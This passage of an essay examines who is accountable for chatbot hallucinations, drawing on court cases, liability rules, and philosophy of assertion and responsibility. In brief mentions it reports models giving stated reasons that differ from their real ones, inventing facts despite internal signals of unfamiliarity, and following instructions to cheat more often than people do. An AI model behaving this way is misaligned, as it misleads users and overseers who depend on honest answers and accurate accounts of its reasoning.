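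The Act doesn't give victims compensation either. The Munich court noted that the Act lets people complain to a market-surveillance authority, in addition to their existing legal remedies. Li and colleagues object more broadly, arguing that rules focused on accuracy can make people trust a system too much. This fits the finding that people rarely rely less on a system unless they see it make mistakes, and it is a reason to require oversight as well as accuracy.

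### The American contrast

The United States has no equivalent of these EU-wide rules, so most claims depend on state law. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers text that a company's own model generates.

American courts are also still deciding whether a chatbot is a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT isn't one in a Florida case over a mass shooting. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a hallucination, because the false statement is content but the lack of a check that would have caught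 it is part of the design.

State officials can also sue under consumer law. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. The same approach could apply to a company that advertises accuracy it doesn't deliver, though these suits aren't mainly about false answers.

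### When a warning shifts the duty to check

A warning is fair if users can act on it. When ChatGPT told Riehl "I can't open that link", he knew why the summary was unreliable and was able to check it. The notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, and it made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's advice. A company that relies on such a notice should have evidence that the notice changes what users do.

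The warning also has to be consistent with how the company sells the product. Labeling a brainstorming tool as unreliable is reasonable, but a company that advertises quick answers can't reasonably tell people in small print to research every answer themselves. The Munich court made this point about the value of AI Overviews. A legal publisher is in a similar position if it advertises hallucination-free citations but its terms tell lawyers to check them all.

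Moffatt had no practical reason to check the chatbot's answer, because the airline was the authority on its own refund policy. A lawyer, by contrast, must check citations whatever the chatbot's terms say, so a clear warning can fairly leave that responsibility with her. But the warning doesn't excuse the supplier for selling a tool that is worse than advertised.

A warning also can't bind people who never saw it. Walters hadn't agreed to any terms, and the warnings counted against him only because they affected how Riehl understood the answer. If Riehl had ignored them and believed the answer, Walters would have suffered the harm with no chance to prevent it. For physical injury, companies can't exclude their liability under the Product Liability Directive by contract, and a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

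### For and against strict liability

Developers' best argument against strict liability, which Cason accepted, is that a model that answers any question will sometimes be wrong, so liability for every harmful error would punish careful and careless companies alike. Strict liability could also make chatbots too cautious. A chatbot that refused to discuss any living person would be safe from defamation claims but useless for much ordinary research. In the scoring formula, strict liability amounts to a high penalty $L$ for wrong answers with no reward for the right answers lost when a model abstains.

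Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm its product causes, but it doesn't forbid the product. If one answer in a million caused a loss of $10,000, the cost would average one cent per answer. An airline could easily afford that, while the provider of a free chatbot might not. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges found that the company hadn't explained or supported this claim.

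Developers also say they can't foresee what users will ask or what websites will contain. This is a good reason not to presume they knew about a particular falsehood, but a weaker reason to make the person harmed by it bear the loss, since that person had even less control over the answer.

In *Walters*, a technology law clinic at New York University proposed a middle course. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that the clinic urged the judge to ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the harm with a different design. A court could then ask what that design would have cost and how many good answers it would have lost. By that standard, a company that skipped a cheap check on whether its model's references exist would have a much weaker defense than one whose model got an obscure birthday wrong.

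The clinic's test works well for developers, whose models answer questions on every subject, especially if it includes a duty to act quickly on complaints. Deployers should face a stricter rule for statements about their own services, because they know the right answer and profit when customers rely on what the system tells them. Physical injury also justifies strict liability, since a company can insure against it more easily than a patient can bear it.

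## Whether a machine can be held to account for what it says

The tribunal in *Moffatt* quickly dismissed the idea that a chatbot could be responsible for its own words and held the airline liable instead. A general-purpose chatbot does not so obviously speak for someone else, and philosophers have considered more seriously whether the machine itself could be held accountable for its claims.

To answer for the phrase "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", the grant writer has to recognise that a reviewer who questions it is asking for reasons, and know what would count as a reason. She has to be able to withdraw the phrase and leave it out of her next application. She also has to care if the reviewer thinks less of her, or the challenge would have no force.

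### Reasons, revision and reputation

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that a language model cannot grasp reasons. It draws on Martin Heidegger's view that people understand things by being involved with them. A hammer, for example, is first of all something to build with. A model has only the relations between words. If someone asks it to explain how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle, who died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born, it may do so, even though it can give both men's dates correctly.

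Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to filters that leave the basic design unchanged. It is hard to see what model behavior would count against their view. They also claim that a model can't abstain because it must always produce another token, but the next tokens can be "I don't know".

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) argue that understanding comes in degrees. Blind people can partly grasp what "red" means from how the word relates to other words, and concepts such as addition depend even less on the senses. A toddler who says "dino!" at a picture of a dinosaur has some idea of what dinosaurs are, though a poor one. Williams and Bayne think a chatbot may have a firmer grasp of many concepts than a young child does.

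The larger problem for accountability is that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. A listener can still check whether those reasons are good, but can't rely on them to explain an error.

Chatbots readily withdraw claims when users object, but the correction usually lasts only as long as the conversation. The model's parameters stay the same, so another user who asks about PGGB an hour later may get the same wrong answer. Only the developer can make a lasting correction for all users. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, applies Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication and similarly concludes that a chatbot adapts to what people type but doesn't reflect on the norms it follows and change its behavior accordingly.

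According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) think listeners can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and training on human ratings may make some models sensitive to this. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a current chatbot is worse off when people stop trusting it. They compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody has punished it. They suggest that losing credibility would probably be bad for a machine only if the machine were conscious or cared about something.

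When people stop trusting ChatGPT, however, OpenAI is worse off. The sanction can work, but it works on the company.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have some of the capacities that assertion requires and others only in part. The same is true of toddlers, though in different respects. The term describes this in-between case well, but someone else must still answer for a chatbot's claims, as parents do for a toddler's.

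### Whether chatbots produce bullshit

A speaker who loses nothing by being wrong may have no reason to care about being right. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that chatbots are like this, and that their output is therefore bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Bullshitters don't care what the truth is and may be right by accident, whereas liars pay attention to the truth because they want to hide it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt's further point that bullshitters may not deceive anyone about the facts, but do try to deceive people about what they are up to.

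*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article by three philosophers in Scientific American, argues that a chatbot is bullshitting even when its statements are true. The argument is meant to work whether or not a chatbot has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, it intends to produce convincing, humanlike text, because its designers built it to do that.

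*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. Hicks and his co-authors allow for this by distinguishing hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are confident only that chatbots produce the soft kind.

But researchers can test whether a model is indifferent to truth, and not all the results support that charge. Williams and Bayne cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found patterns in the activations of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activations along these patterns, the models treated false statements as true, and vice versa. Other researchers urge caution about inferring beliefs from such results. Still, the results count against what *The Epistemic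 Crisis of Artificial Intelligence as an Agent Without Responsibility* (Özer, 2026) claims, that a language model has no internal mechanism for distinguishing true from false.

Training also gives a model a function beyond sounding human when the developer rewards correct answers and honest abstentions. Butlin and Viebahn accept that suitably trained models can have the function of describing the world, though they doubt that such models assert anything. The charge of bullshit is more convincing when a developer rewards lucky guesses or flattery.

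An internal signal can also make the charge of bullshitting more serious. The Polish models in Brzezinka's study had internal signals marking names as unfamiliar, but still made up careers for them. A model that answers despite such a signal is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter, who could pay attention to the truth but doesn't, than a model without one, which is merely ignorant. How far the charge applies therefore depends on how much a model's internal signals affect its answers, which varies between models.

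Hicks and his co-authors reasonably worry that treating chatbots as agents may shift blame away from users and programmers. But calling a chatbot a "bullshitter" also makes it sound like an agent and could have the same effect. The word fits some users better. A grant writer who copies a chatbot's phrase without caring whether it is true is a bullshitter in the ordinary sense, whether or not the chatbot is one.

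### Testimony or an instrument reading

Whether a chatbot makes assertions also affects what a listener is entitled to believe. When a colleague says that the train leaves at nine, many philosophers think the listener can normally believe it without further evidence, because the colleague has vouched for it and will have to explain herself if she is wrong. Nobody vouches for a thermometer reading in this way, so people need evidence that the thermometer is accurate in the conditions where they are using it before they rely on it.

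Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that theories of assertion are modelled too closely on humans. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they suggest setting aside what is peculiar to humans to find a notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither develop such a theory nor show that it would be better than existing ones.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that language models can't assert, because people who converse cooperatively owe each other a kind of respect that nobody owes a model. But it considers the reply that a model's "quasi-assertions" might still pass on knowledge as human assertions do. If a computer announces a flight over an airport loudspeaker, passengers seem to learn as much as they would from an employee. The example is persuasive partly because the airport is responsible for the announcement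 and owes passengers an explanation if it is wrong.

In what Philip Nickel calls proxy assertion, one party speaks and another is responsible for what is said. If a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, he is responsible for the request, although she does the talking. Similarly, a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines can be responsible for their content. Williams and Bayne point out that this works only if somebody is in the father's position. With a general-purpose chatbot, it often isn't clear who that would be, because nobody has endorsed its answers in advance.

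Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe and connects the study of chatbots with the way people learn from scientific instruments. Mallory suggests that it may sometimes be better to trust a chatbot's output than human testimony. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account puts chatbots in the same category as calculators, although chatbots come closer to human speech in substance as well as in appearance. That may be true, but a listener can rely on an instrument without settling how humanlike it is.

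A chatbot's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of question. With web search, it may be reliable on short factual questions but not on the details of research papers. Someone who treats a chatbot as an instrument therefore needs to know how accurate it has been on the kind of question they are asking, and few users know this.

The two views also lead to different replies when someone challenges the user. Moffatt could say that the airline had promised the refund, and the airline then had to answer the challenge. The grant writer can say only that her instrument gave this reading, and she must then show why she thought it was reliable for obscure acronyms.

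### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that makers of learning machines often can't be responsible for what the machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manual for an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, which gives its operator control over it. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

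A learning machine has no such specification. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, and a machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways its maker never saw. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator didn't choose this, and the manufacturer couldn't predict it. Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so it has to deal with a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

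One reply is that makers can foresee a general tendency without foreseeing each instance. OpenAI could have predicted that ChatGPT would invent meanings for some obscure acronyms, though nobody there could have predicted "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote, saying that even if 97% of elevators perform close to their best, this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible.

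This requires more foresight than people demand elsewhere. A restaurant owner who knows that one in fifty of her oysters is bad can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know which one. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without properly disclosing their dangers, which already closes part of the responsibility gap.

Another of Matthias's examples suggests that developers have more control than he allows. The designers of a system for diagnosing lung cancer accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Matthias takes this to show that they did the best they could, but it also shows that they could influence what kinds of errors the system made. A chatbot's developer can do the same by training it to abstain more or less often. The developer can also test the same model that people will use, because a chatbot's parameters don't normally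 change between updates.

Some of the responsibility gap remains. A developer could publish its error rates and adopt every reasonable safeguard, and the model could still invent a reference. Perhaps nobody would deserve blame for that error. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes. On Duff's view, a blameless company would still owe people an explanation, and it could also correct the error.

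In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that proxy accounts can't close the responsibility gap for speech. He thinks people can't make sense of their dealings with chatbots without attributing responsibility to the chatbots themselves. That leaves a choice between denying that chatbots really speak and broadening the notion of responsibility, and he favours broadening it.

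People may treat chatbots as Löhr describes, but doing so can mislead them. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, he treated it like a colleague, but unlike a colleague, it had no reputation to protect.

### Blaming the nearest human

When nobody clearly controls a system, people may blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

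During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they turned off emergency pumps that the reactor needed. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

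In the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. The right response was to lower the nose. The plane's angle to the airflow had become so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted, as if he had just made things worse.

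Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but she argues that the attention paid to them obscured the roles of designers, managers and regulators. As a counterexample, she cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. The fault was in its software, and the manufacturer got the blame. Months of investigation had already established this by the time the accidents became widely known.

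The crumple zone concept doesn't excuse everyone blamed for a machine's error. LoDuca, for example, could have looked up the cases in *Mata*. The reviewer with 20 minutes to check 40 references is much closer to Elish's operators, because she has formal authority over the document but little practical control over what gets through. An organisation that hires such a reviewer mainly so that it can say a person approved the document has deliberately created a crumple zone.

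Elish relies on a few famous accidents and the news coverage of them, so her work shows how blame can be misplaced but not how often this happens. It also does not provide a rule for dividing blame correctly.

### Blame for poor inquiry

One way to find such a rule is to look at what people blame each other for when they believe or repeat something false. The philosopher Cameron Boult describes epistemic blame as a change in a relationship. People who discover that a colleague has been careless with the facts stop taking her word, at least on some subjects. People can also stop relying on a chatbot, but they would do the same with a broken thermometer. The colleague can win back their trust by apologising and taking more care, whereas people usually have to wait for a chatbot's developer to replace the model with a better one.

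A person can be at fault for believing something without good evidence, even if the belief is true. In an 1877 essay, W. K. Clifford imagines a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship but talks himself out of them and sends it to sea full of passengers. The ship sinks. Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths, even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. In Clifford's view, he would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived. By the same reasoning, an author who copies a reference without checking it is at fault even if the cited work happens to exist.

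People are also unreliable at explaining their own reasoning. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they didn't mention its position. It would be unfair to demand that a machine always report the true causes of its answers when people can't do so either.

The same standard can apply to people and machines. People can reasonably rely on a source for a particular kind of claim if its error rate on such claims is known and low enough for the stakes, if it gives some warning when it is likely to be wrong, if others can check its grounds, and if its corrections last. The standard doesn't require consciousness or intention. A hospital pharmacist might meet it for drug doses but not for case law, and a chatbot might meet it for national capitals but not for obscure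 acronyms.

But this standard concerns reliance, and accountability also requires that someone bear the consequences of falling short. Özer thinks machines do wrong more readily than people because they don't bear those consequences. He cites a study in which people followed instructions to cheat 25% to 40% of the time and machines did so 60% to 90% of the time. Training a model to follow instructions could produce the same result, so the study doesn't prove his explanation. Either way, penalizing a machine won't make it more careful unless a person or a company acts on the penalty.

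### One invented reference and four ways to assign responsibility

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for a source on how often a drug causes a certain side effect. The chatbot invents a paper, and she cites it in her article without looking it up. A reviewer has one afternoon and 60 references, so he checks only the ten that the main argument depends on, and the invented paper isn't one of them. The publisher has a program that would flag the reference for a few cents, but doesn't run it. After publication, a hospital pharmacist spends two days looking for the invented paper.

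**The user alone.** The author vouched for the reference and could have looked it up in a minute, so it is right to hold her responsible. The rule is also simple, since the pharmacist knows whom to ask. But it gives nobody else a reason to prevent the next error. If 10,000 authors each take one reference from the chatbot, 2% of these are invented, and 90% of authors check, about 20 invented references will get into articles. If stricter penalties raised the share of authors who check to 95%, about ten would still get in. If publishers instead ran a program that caught 95% of the original 20, only about one would. Holding only the user responsible therefore overlooks checks by publishers, which may be the cheapest remedy.

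Holding only the developer accountable puts pressure on the company that can reduce invented references for all 10,000 authors at once. The company can also measure how often its model invents references, while an author sees only a few examples. But this rule would let an author take credit for an article while disclaiming its contents. She would have less reason to check it, and the developer can't read every article that uses its model. The rule also wouldn't cover false references that she invents herself or copies from another paper.

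If accountability is shared according to control and knowledge, each party answers for what it could have prevented and should have known. The author answers for citing a paper she hadn't read. The publisher answers for not running an easy check, and the developer for how often its model invents papers and whether the product checks that they exist. The reviewer answers for the ten references he opened and for telling the editor that he hadn't opened the other 50, but he doesn't take the blame for failures he had little control over.

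The main objection is that everyone can point to someone else. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this "the problem of many hands". But even if the publisher was careless too, the author is just as answerable for not reading the paper. Compensation is different, because the pharmacist shouldn't be paid twice for the two lost days. One party should therefore have to deal with the complaint first and sort out the costs with the others later. The publisher is the best choice, since it can correct the article and knows how to reach the author.

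A chatbot can't compensate the pharmacist, but it could be held to account in a limited sense if the invented paper went on the record of the model that produced it. If the record became bad enough, publishers could stop accepting references from that model until its developer had fixed the problem, much like suspending a licence. This goes some way towards the broader notion of responsibility that Löhr wants. It would also help future users, because an error rate belongs to a model and not to any one author.

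A record like this works only if people maintain it and the developer has something to lose. Otherwise a company could retire the model, release another under a new name and leave the bad record behind. It could also tell the pharmacist that the chatbot was responsible, as Air Canada in effect told Moffatt. The record is therefore a useful addition to shared responsibility but can't replace it. That could change if a future system kept its corrections, had its own money to pay for the harm it caused, and had interests that a loss of trust could damage. Current chatbots keep corrections poorly and have no money, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think they have interests.
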